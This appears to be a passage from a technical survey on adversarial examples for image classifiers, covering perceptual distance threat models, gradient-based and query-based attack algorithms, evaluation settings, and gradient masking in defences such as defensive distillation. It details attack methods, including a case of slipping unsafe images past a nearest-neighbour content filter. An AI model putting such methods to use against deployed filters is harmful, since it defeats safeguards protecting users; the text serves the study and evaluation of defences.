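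A spatial threat model limits how much an image moves rather than how much its pixel values change. Tramèr and Boneh, for example, tried rotations and shifts. StAdv, a more flexible attack, gives each pixel its own small displacement but keeps neighbouring displacements similar, so the picture bends smoothly. Each of these rules describes one kind of harmless change well but leaves out the rest.

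### Comparing images inside a network

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) covers many kinds of change at once by comparing how two images activate a neural network. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used it to define what an attacker may do. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run each image through a fixed image classifier and record the activations of its layers. Each layer has several channels at every position of a grid.
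2. At every position, scale the list of channel values to length 1.
3. Divide each layer's values by √(w_l h_l), where w_l and h_l are the width and height of its grid, and join all layers into one long list φ(x).
4. Take the straight-line distance between the two lists.

$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2$$

The original version also weights the channels to fit human judgements of similarity, but Laidlaw and colleagues left out the weights. Their attacker may use any image x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. They call this the neural perceptual threat model and adversarially trained networks against it.

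They first checked the distance against human perception. Online participants saw two images for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether they were the same or different. The pairs came from seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. The average LPIPS distance of an attack, computed with an older classifier, AlexNet, correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed it. Because this correlation is between group averages, it is weaker evidence about any single image. The test also measured whether people could see a difference, and many visible changes don't change an image's label.

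The main test used unforeseen attacks, which are kinds of attack not used in training. The table shows accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes, with each attack bounded so that people found the changes about equally noticeable. The recolouring attack shifts an image's colours, and the JPEG attack alters the frequency components that image compression uses.

| Attack | Trained on ℓ∞ | Trained on ℓ2 | Trained on LPIPS |
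|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
| ℓ2 | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
| JPEG | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| StAdv | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| Recolouring | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% |
| Worst of the five attacks | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% |
| Strongest LPIPS attack | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

The LPIPS-trained network was not trained on any of the five attacks, yet its accuracy under the worst of them was more than double that of the next best network. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that attacks people notice at the same rate have similar LPIPS distances but very different ℓp distances, so one moderate LPIPS budget covers them all. On CIFAR-10, an LPIPS-trained network reached 27.8% accuracy under the worst of four attacks, against 21.4% for a network trained on all four. Its accuracy on clean images was much lower, at 71.6% against 84.0%.

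The last row of the table shows that the network has almost no robustness under the threat model it was trained for. It did improve against the five other attacks, but not because it solved the perceptual problem.

### Can an attacker fool the distance itself?

LPIPS uses a neural network to compute distance, and neural networks have adversarial examples. An attacker might find two images that look alike but are far apart by the network's measure, or two that look different but are close. The first kind is easy to produce. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) attacked DreamSim, a newer distance that combines three large image networks. A change that no viewer would notice moved an image as far from its original, measured by DreamSim, as an unrelated picture would be.

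*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) compared several distances on NIGHTS, a collection of image triplets. For each triplet, people had judged which of two images was more similar to a reference image. The test was whether the image they chose was also closer to the reference under each distance. The attacker could change the reference image.

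| Distance | Agreement with people | Under ℓ∞ of 4/255 | Under ℓ2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% |

R-LPIPS applies adversarial training to LPIPS, while LipSim is designed to have provable robustness. LipSim's network f is built so that changing the input moves the output by at most the same ℓ2 distance, and every output has length 1. The distance between two images is 1 minus the inner product of their outputs. If an attacker adds δ to the first image, the inner product changes by at most ‖f(x+δ) − f(x)‖₂, which is at most ‖δ‖₂, so the distance between the images also changes by at most ‖δ‖₂.

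For a triplet with candidates x₀ and x₁, let M be the gap between their distances to the reference. The choice provably stays the same for every change up to

$$R=\frac{M}{\|f(x_0)-f(x_1)\|_2}$$

Since the outputs have length 1, M can't exceed the denominator, so R is never greater than 1. The method therefore can't certify a radius as large as the ℓ2 attack in the table, which has length 3.

The best results came from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Croce and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned it on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Its agreement with people on unaltered triplets rose from 87.2% to 92.3%, even though adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. They suggest that the training suppresses features that mean nothing to people. The approach is somewhat circular, because the distance is meant to improve on norms, but an ℓ∞ norm defined both its training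 and its test. A high score on that test shows that small pixel changes don't disturb the distance, but not that images close by this distance look alike.

In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) used LPIPS as the distance and proved robustness under it. Their classifier stores a set of learned prototypes for each class and gives each image the class of the nearest one. Suppose the nearest correct prototype is at distance a and the nearest wrong one at distance b. If the image moves by r, the first distance grows to at most a + r and the second shrinks to at least b − r, so the predicted class can't change while r < (b − a)/2. With a sharper version of this bound, they certified 40.5% of CIFAR-10 test images, while the network that Laidlaw and colleagues trained kept 9.8% accuracy under attack.

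But this robustness did not carry over to other attacks. Under ℓ∞ changes, the classifier's accuracy was 49% at 1/255, 2% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255. This is probably because a faint change in the pixels can produce a large LPIPS distance, which puts the image outside the certified region. Ghazanfari and colleagues found the same weakness in DreamSim. The proof covers every image whose AlexNet activations are close to the original's, but some images that look identical to the original have distant activations.

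### Attackers who have no need to hide

Using any of these distances to measure robustness assumes that the attacker wants the image to look unchanged. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that real attackers seldom need this. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their threat model leaves out adversarial patches, which are conspicuous stickers that fool a classifier without changing what the rest of the picture shows. An unrestricted threat model would include them, since it allows any image that people and the classifier label differently. But only people can judge which images those are, so robustness under this threat model is hard to test automatically.

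Some attackers do have a reason to keep changes faint, such as someone who wants a pornographic image to pass a filter but still look the same to viewers. Croce and colleagues tested a filter that gives each image the label of its nearest neighbour in a labelled collection. When the filter used ordinary CLIP to measure distance, an attack at 8/255 lowered the share of unsafe images it caught from 91.6% to 4.2%. With a robust version of CLIP, the share fell from 92.2% to 75.0%.

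## How do attack algorithms search for adversarial examples?

Every accuracy under attack in the previous sections depends on the attack algorithm used, and a weaker algorithm would have given a higher figure. Most of these algorithms build on the fact that, for a linear classifier, a formula gives the distance to the nearest error without a search. A neural network is only roughly linear near any one image, so an attack has to apply the formula repeatedly or follow the gradient in small steps.

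### The nearest error of a linear classifier

Suppose a classifier computes the score s(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + b from two input values and outputs "yes" when the score is positive. One input has a score of 1, and "yes" is the correct output. To reach the boundary, where the score is 0, an attacker needs a perturbation δ with 3δ₁ − 4δ₂ = −1. The smallest such perturbation depends on the norm used to measure its size.

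| Norm | Smallest perturbation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (−0.12, 0.16) | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| ℓ∞ | (−1/7, 1/7) | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 |
| ℓ1 | (0, 1/4) | 1/4 = 0.25 |

With the weight vector w = (3, −4), an attacker minimizing ℓ1 distance changes only the second value, because its weight is larger in magnitude. Under ℓ∞, only the largest change counts, so the attacker changes both values by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the score. Under ℓ2, the attacker moves the input directly opposite to w, which is the shortest path.

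The general rule follows from Hölder's inequality:

$$|w\cdot\delta|\le\|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The norm ℓq is called the dual of ℓp. A perturbation of size ε can lower the score by at most ε‖w‖_q, and some perturbation of that size always achieves this. The distance to the boundary is therefore the score divided by the dual norm of the weights:

$$d_p(x)=\frac{|s(x)|}{\|w\|_q}$$

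The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself, which gives √(3² + 4²) = 5. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, which gives 3 + 4 = 7, and the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, which gives 4.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses the whole ℓ∞ budget in one step:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

When the correct answer is "yes", the logistic regression loss is log(1 + e^(−s)), and its gradient with respect to x is −w/(1 + e^s). The denominator is positive, so the gradient's components have the same signs as those of −w. In the example, FGSM adds ε(−1, 1), which lowers the score by 7ε and reaches the boundary at ε = 1/7. No ℓ∞ perturbation of the same size lowers the score more, so FGSM is the exact ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier. On a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with a budget of 0.25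 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

FGSM changes a linear classifier's score by an amount that grows with the number of inputs. If the classifier has n inputs and its weights have an average absolute value of m, the score moves by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, this is about 96m when ε is 8/255.

### From one step to many

A neural network's gradient at x describes the loss only near x, but FGSM uses it to step all the way to the edge of the budget. Suppose the score is 1 − 5z + 5z² after moving a fraction z of the way to that edge, and a negative score is an error. Errors then lie between z ≈ 0.28 and z ≈ 0.72. FGSM moves straight to z = 1, where the score is 1 again, and misses the errors. An attack that moves by 0.1 at a time finds an error on its third step, at z = 0.3, where the score is −0.05.

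PGD takes such smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the result to the nearest point in the permitted region. Under an ℓ∞ budget, Π clips every value to the range from x_i − ε to x_i + ε, and then to the range from 0 to 1. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attack steps along the gradient scaled to a fixed length, and Π shrinks the perturbation to length ε if it is longer.

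PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. Different starting points can lead to different local maxima of the loss, so evaluators often run the attack several times on each image and count the attack as successful if any run finds an error. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 from a random start to train their CIFAR-10 network, and 20 such steps to test it.

### Searching for the smallest change

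FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, which search for the highest loss within a stated distance, while minimum-norm attacks search for the nearest misclassified input at any distance. These correspond to the two definitions of robustness, worst-case loss and minimum distance. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives a distance for every image, so it can estimate the whole robustness curve, while PGD needs a new run for each budget.

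Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, developed a minimum-norm attack that many later evaluations adopted. The condition that the network must predict class t is hard to handle with gradients, because the predicted label stays constant and then jumps. They replaced it with a penalty computed from the logits Z:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_2^2+c\,g(x+\delta),\qquad g(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big)$$

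The function g, called a margin loss, is positive as long as another class has a higher logit than t. With κ = 0, it drops to zero once t has the highest logit, and the attack then only has to shorten the perturbation. A larger κ makes the attack continue until t's logit exceeds all others by κ, which produces more confident errors.

The constant c sets the trade-off between keeping the perturbation small and making the model answer wrongly. In a test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the adversarial examples it found were farther from the original image. Carlini and Wagner therefore chose c separately for each image by a binary search, with 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps each. To keep every value between 0 and 1 without clipping, they wrote the altered image as (tanh(v) + 1)/2 and searched over v. They also rounded the result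 to the 256 levels that an image file can store. Rounding can undo a very small perturbation, so they repaired the attack when necessary.

"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compared seven loss functions. The best found adversarial examples about three times closer to the original image than the worst, which was cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The gradient of cross-entropy averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example, about half a million times larger. No single value of c, the weight on the loss relative to distance, works throughout the search, because a value large enough to start the search makes the loss far outweigh distance later on.

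Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, took a faster route by applying the linear formula directly. If the network assigns x to class k, then for every other class l the attack computes the gradient difference w_l = ∇Z_l − ∇Z_k and the estimated distance |Z_l − Z_k| / ‖w_l‖₂. It picks the class with the smallest estimate and steps to the estimated boundary:

$$r=\frac{|Z_l-Z_k|}{\|w_l\|_2^{2}}\,w_l$$

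It then repeats the calculation at the new point until the label changes, and lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. On the linear classifier above, a single step is exact. On the curved score 1 − 5z + 5z², three steps lead to z = 0.2, 0.267 and 0.276, and the last is almost exactly at the nearest edge of the error region.

On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 length, against 4.7% for FGSM. The comparison favours DeepFool because FGSM is an ℓ∞ attack and used the same perturbation size for every image, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. However, DeepFool stops at the first error it finds and has no mechanism for moving towards one closer to the original image.

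Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, addressed this weakness with an attack known as FAB. At each step it estimates the nearest boundary as DeepFool does, and then projects both the current point and the original image onto it. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections:

$$x^{t+1}=(1-a)\,P(x^{t})+a\,P(x)$$

P projects onto the estimated boundary while keeping each value between 0 and 1. The weight a, which is at most 0.1 in most of the FAB paper's experiments, pulls the search towards the original image x. The full version also steps slightly past the boundary. Whenever the new point is an error, FAB records it, moves a tenth of the way back to x and continues from there. It can therefore follow the boundary to errors closer and closer to x.

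Croce and Hein compared the attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five budgets per norm, with 100 restarts each for FAB and PGD. FAB reduced average accuracy to 45.5% for ℓ∞, 35.6% for ℓ2 and 29.5% for ℓ1, compared with 46.1%, 44.9% and 49.5% for PGD. DeepFool did much worse, and in one ℓ2 case it left accuracy 91 points higher than the best attack did. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, however, PGD reduced accuracy by about one point more than FAB under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

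Rankings of attacks also depend on who runs them. Carlini and Wagner measured an average distance of 0.17 for their own attack on a CIFAR-10 network and 0.85 for DeepFool. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) tested a network of the same design and found that DeepFool's perturbations were slightly smaller than those of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The two groups used different implementations of DeepFool, and one reported means and the other medians, but neither difference obviously explains why only Carlini and Wagner found DeepFool's distances to be five times larger.

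Researchers also haven't settled whether minimum-norm attacks are good enough at one fixed budget. Scionis and colleagues combined several of them and, on 12 of 13 defended models, came at least as close to the lowest known ℓ2 robustness curve as AutoAttack did. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports a less favourable result for attacks that change a few pixels. Two older attacks, one of them the minimum-norm attack σ-zero, left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many CIFAR-10 images correctly classified as a set of fixed-budget attacks did.

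### Any wrong class or a chosen one

An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct class, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class. Targeted attacks usually have to change the input more. Carlini and Wagner targeted every wrong class for each CIFAR-10 image and found an average ℓ2 distance of 0.17 to the easiest class, 0.33 to a random one and 0.51 to the hardest. A defence tested only against random targets would therefore look about twice as robust as it is against an attacker who will accept any error.

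The difference is larger for weak attacks. On the same network, FGSM reached the easiest target class for 99% of the images, a random one for 51% and the hardest for 1%.

Targeted attacks are still useful for measuring untargeted robustness. An evaluator can aim at each wrong class and keep the misclassified input closest to the original, even if it lands in a class other than the target. Carlini and Wagner regard an ordinary untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute. Aiming at all of 1,000 classes, or even computing every boundary, takes a lot of computation, so Croce and Hein built a version of FAB that aims only at the classes with the highest scores. It nearly always found more errors than ordinary FAB on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but ordinary FAB nearly always did better on MNIST.

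### Searching without gradients

Attackers without access to the model can't compute its gradients, so they use attacks that don't need them. Evaluators with full access also use these attacks, since some defences have gradients that point the wrong way. Some of these attacks need a similar model, some need the target's scores, and others need only its labels.

A transfer attack creates adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) explains that this can work even when the two networks have very different structures, if they were trained on similar data. The attacker may train a substitute on a small amount of data, or attack several substitutes together so that the examples depend less on the quirks of any one model.

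The strength of a transfer attack depends heavily on the substitute. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 50.0% accuracy under seven-step PGD. Examples from an independently trained copy of the defended network reduced its accuracy to 64.2%, while those from an undefended copy reduced it only to 86.0%. Examples made with the Carlini-Wagner loss transferred poorly even from the defended copy, reducing accuracy to 78.7%, although the same loss reduced it to 46.8% in a direct attack. This is probably because the margin loss with a small κ stops just past the substitute's decision boundary, which differs from the target's.

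If the target reveals its scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient from queries. The simplest way is to change one input value by a small amount h in both directions and compare the losses:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+he_i)-L(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

where e_i is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere. This takes 6,144 queries for one gradient of a CIFAR-10 image and about 300,000 for a resized ImageNet image. Later attacks save queries by moving many values at once in random directions, or by searching only among smoother, lower-dimensional perturbations. All of them still fail where the true gradient is misleading, because they approximate the same quantity.

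Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, avoid gradients altogether. The ℓ∞ version of their attack works as follows:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image, with each colour value in a stripe moved up or down by the full ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, choose at random whether to set the perturbation to +ε or −ε throughout the square.
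3. Query the model, and keep the change only if it reduces the lead of the correct class over the strongest wrong one.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the model makes an error or the queries run out.

The first squares cover about 5% of the image, or 7 by 7 pixels in CIFAR-10. Squares work well against convolutional networks, whose filters process small square patches, because a square contains more complete patches than any other shape of the same area. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 0.05, Square Attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 727 for Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients. Replacing the squares with scattered pixels raised the average to 339. On another network, VGG-16, the initial stripes alone caused an error for at least half of the images.

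Square Attack can rival attacks that have full access to the network. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to 88.25%, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box attack at the time. It used 50 restarts of up to 20,000 queries per image.

Brendel and colleagues showed that an attack can find adversarial examples using only the labels a model outputs. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves it closer to the original. At each step, it moves the image a short distance in a random direction while keeping its distance from the original the same. If the label is still wrong, it then takes a small step towards the original. It discards any move that restores the correct label. It also adjusts its step length so that about half of the sideways moves keep the label wrong, which suggests that the boundary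 is nearly flat at that scale.

On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were a little smaller than the Carlini-Wagner attack's and a little larger than DeepFool's. But it used about 1.2 million predictions per image, while the Carlini-Wagner attack used 16,000 predictions and 16,000 gradients, and DeepFool used 7 predictions and 37 gradients. The Boundary Attack needs far fewer predictions to produce an image that is noticeably altered but still recognizable. It also fooled two commercial systems that identified brands and celebrities.

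*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) makes better use of the labels by estimating the direction of a gradient from them, without using the model's scores. At a point on the boundary, it tries n small random steps u_i and records φ_i = 1 if the model's answer is wrong and −1 if it is right. The average of φ_i u_i points roughly into the wrong class, at right angles to the boundary. As *PopSkipJump* (2021) describes it, the attack moves in this direction and then returns to the boundary by binary search. The length of the move at step t is the current distance to the original input divided by √t.

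### How the settings change the result

After choosing an attack, an evaluator also has to choose its settings. Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network with several versions of PGD, all with a budget of 0.3 and a step size of 0.01.

| Attack | Steps | Random starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | none | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
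| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The error rate under the strongest attack is more than twice that under FGSM. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

The step size and the number of steps have to suit each other. An attack that starts at the original image and takes 20 steps of ε/75 can use only 27% of its budget. Forty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel value from the centre of Mądry and colleagues' permitted range to its edge, but crossing the whole range takes 60. This may be one reason why 100 steps did better. If the steps are too large, the attack can jump back and forth over a narrow region of errors.

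The effect of restarts varies much more between models. If one random start finds an error with probability q, then R independent starts all fail with probability (1 − q)^R. For q = 0.1%, 100 starts find an error only 9.5% of the time, while 10,000 almost always do. Andriushchenko and colleagues report such a case for clean logit pairing, an MNIST defence that had 62.4% accuracy under PGD with one start and 4.1% with 10,000. A single run of Square Attack reduced accuracy to 6.1%. PGD may also still miss many errors after many restarts. In the same study, with ℓ2 changes of up to 2.5, PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to 69.2% with one start, 51.3% with ten and 36.0% with 100, while Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

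The loss function can matter more than any of these settings. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with a new loss function, at a budget of 8/255. PGD on cross-entropy left it with 90.2% accuracy, whether the step size was ε/10 or ε/2. They then divided its logits by a million, which doesn't change any predictions and so leaves the true robustness unchanged. The same attack now left 12.9% accuracy with a step size of ε/10 and 2.5% with ε/2.

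The reason is that the gradient of cross-entropy is a sum over the wrong classes, each weighted by the probability p_j that the network assigns to it:

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{j\ne y}p_j\,\big(\nabla_x Z_j-\nabla_x Z_y\big)$$

Very large logits push these probabilities so close to zero that the computer rounds them to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to step in. FAB uses the ratio of a logit difference to the size of its gradient, which stays the same when all logits are multiplied by the same number. FAB reduced the original network's accuracy to 0.3% without any adjustment.

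By contrast, the choice of loss made little difference on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 45.8% under PGD with cross-entropy loss and 46.8% with the Carlini-Wagner loss.

Evaluators can examine each step of an attack as well as its final result. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small classifiers of clothing images, one undefended and two adversarially trained with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. At a budget of 0.1, the loss levelled off before the last step, which suggests more steps from the same start would have added little. The undefended model mostly failed at the first step, but the model trained at 0.1 classified some images correctly for many steps before failing. With a shorter attack, an evaluator would have counted those images as robust.

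The evidence doesn't support Durgule's further conclusion that the average loss along the path is a poor guide to robustness. The two trained models had similar loss curves under attacks at a budget of 0.1, but the accuracies Durgule compares them with, 8.4% and 68.2%, come from attacks at 0.2. At 0.1 the models had accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3%, so one would expect similar losses. The study always set the step size to a quarter of the budget, so it gives no evidence about the effect of step size.

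### Why FGSM alone is no test

FGSM works well against undefended models. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, it reduced the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%. But a model can resist FGSM without being robust. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large budget, the networks learned to recognize the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD.

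An early result in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* showed that FGSM can miss adversarial examples within its distance budget. An MNIST network trained on FGSM examples had an error rate of 17.9% when FGSM used the network's own gradients, but 19.6% on examples made for a different, undefended network. Because the examples made without knowledge of the network caused more errors, FGSM must have missed some when it used the network's own gradients.

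A larger budget does not necessarily help either. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets FGSM could not fool a network on every image, however large they made ε. Mądry and colleagues cite a defence with a reported accuracy of 70% under FGSM at a budget of 0.7, even though that budget is more than enough to turn every image a uniform grey.

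## Why can a weak defence stop standard attacks?

Most attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can stop them just by making the gradient useless, even if it removes no adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking.

### A zero gradient next to an error

The linear classifier from the previous section, s(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + b with b = −0.1, gives the input (0.52, 0.33) a score of 0.14. The answer is therefore "yes", and the input's ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is 0.14/7 = 0.02.

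Now suppose a defender rounds both values to the nearest tenth before classifying them. The classifier receives (0.5, 0.3) and computes a score of 0.2. A tiny change to either input doesn't change the rounded values, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to step in. But raising x₂ by 0.02 makes it round to 0.4, and the score drops to −0.2. The nearest error is as close as it was before, so rounding adds no robustness.

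*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls a gradient like this one shattered, meaning that it is missing or wrong because of a non-differentiable step or a numerical error. The paper calls a gradient stochastic if the defence draws random numbers for each input, because a single computed gradient then reflects only one draw. Gradients can also vanish or explode in very long computations, since the chain rule multiplies one factor per step. Over a hundred steps, shrinking the gradient by 10% each time leaves about 0.003% of it, and enlarging it by 10% each time multiplies it by almost 14,000.

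Quantizing a network to save memory can also mask its gradients as a side effect. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) points out that heavily quantized networks, which round their internal numbers, have zero derivatives almost everywhere. An attacker can get around this by attacking a full-precision copy and using the resulting inputs on the quantized network.

### Defensive distillation

A saturated output can make the gradient vanish even in a network of ordinary depth. This happened with defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed. It works as follows:

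1. Train a network whose logits are divided by a "temperature" T, such as 100, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities.
2. Relabel the training images with this network's probabilities.
3. Train a second network on the new labels, again dividing by T.
4. Use the second network without the division.

On one network, defensive distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to below 0.5% and shrank the attack's gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that it also stopped FGSM.

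Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed why standard attacks fail against this defence in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. A network trained to give confident answers after its logits are divided by 100 learns logits about 100 times larger. In their replication, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. As with the very large logits in the previous section, the wrong classes' probabilities and the gradient then round to zero. A class that trails by 500 logits has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷.

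The original attack used the logits and so avoided this problem, but it failed because it gave equal weight to changes in every logit, including those of classes the network had no chance of choosing. Larger logits made this flaw worse. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, used the gradient of the resulting probabilities instead, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The attack's success rate at producing a chosen wrong class rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, with about 36 pixels changed per image. The modified attack succeeded 86% of the time on an undistilled network, so distillation had given no protection. The attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* succeeded every time on both kinds of network. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), from the group that proposed distillation, acknowledged that attackers could evade it and proposed a variant.

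### Networks that learn to mask

Training on single-step attacks can also produce unintended masking. Adversarial training with FGSM penalizes a network only for its loss at the point FGSM reaches. Training can reduce that loss by making the network robust, or by bending the loss surface so that the step lands where the loss is low. The score 1 − 5z + 5z² from the previous section has such a shape, since FGSM jumps to z = 1 and misses the errors in between. This would explain why Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks had no robustness to PGD.

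Athalye and colleagues cite earlier work on networks that learned to make their gradients point the wrong way, but they reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes gradient masking inevitable. Multi-step training does not rule out learned masking. According to a study cited in *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, masking caused the robustness of TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, to be overestimated under some training settings.

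### Replacing the gradient or averaging it

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with shattered gradients. Suppose a defence applies a non-differentiable function g, such as rounding or JPEG compression, before a classifier f. Each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Run the current image x through g and then f, exactly as the defended model does.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to g(x).
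3. Pass it back to x through a smooth function that resembles g. If g(x) is close to x, use the identity function, which leaves the gradient unchanged.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step and repeat.

In the rounding example, the gradient of the score at (0.5, 0.3) is (3, −4). A step of 0.02 against its signs moves the input to (0.50, 0.35), which the classifier already gets wrong. In general, the approximate gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA may need more steps. The smooth function must replace g only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it on the forward pass, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times weaker against another.

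Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. If the defence applies a random transformation t, the attacker targets the average output over all its possible values:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

At each step, the attack draws k transformations, computes a gradient for each and follows the average. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 across draws. If the variation is normally distributed, one draw gives the right sign 54% of the time, and the average of 100 draws does so 84% of the time.

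### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested these methods on defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. They included all nine accepted papers that argued for white-box robustness without a proof. One of the nine presented a method for detecting adversarial examples, which its developers had not proposed as a defence. They attacked each paper's method under its own threat model, with 100 to 10,000 gradient steps. On ImageNet they used 1,000 images and random target classes, which made the attacker's task harder.

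Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The table gives each defence's accuracy under attack without added adversarial training.

| Defence | Data and budget | Developers' result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, ℓ2 | over 60% | 0% |
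| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 0.031 | no successful attack | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 0.031 | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, ℓ2 | 70% to over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

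Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row changes in jumps, which give a standard attack no useful gradient, so BPDA replaced the jumps with ramps when computing gradients. The developers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack, which BPDA cut to 30%. That is worse than adversarial training alone, because the network had trained against an attack that the encoding weakened.

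Among the input transformations, the attackers used BPDA to defeat JPEG compression, EOT to defeat random cropping, and both to defeat rebuilding the image from patches of clean images. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an image's distances to its neighbours are distributed, and a detector uses this measure to flag unusual images. The attackers needed no gradient through the detector. They made high-confidence adversarial examples for the classifier alone, and the detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

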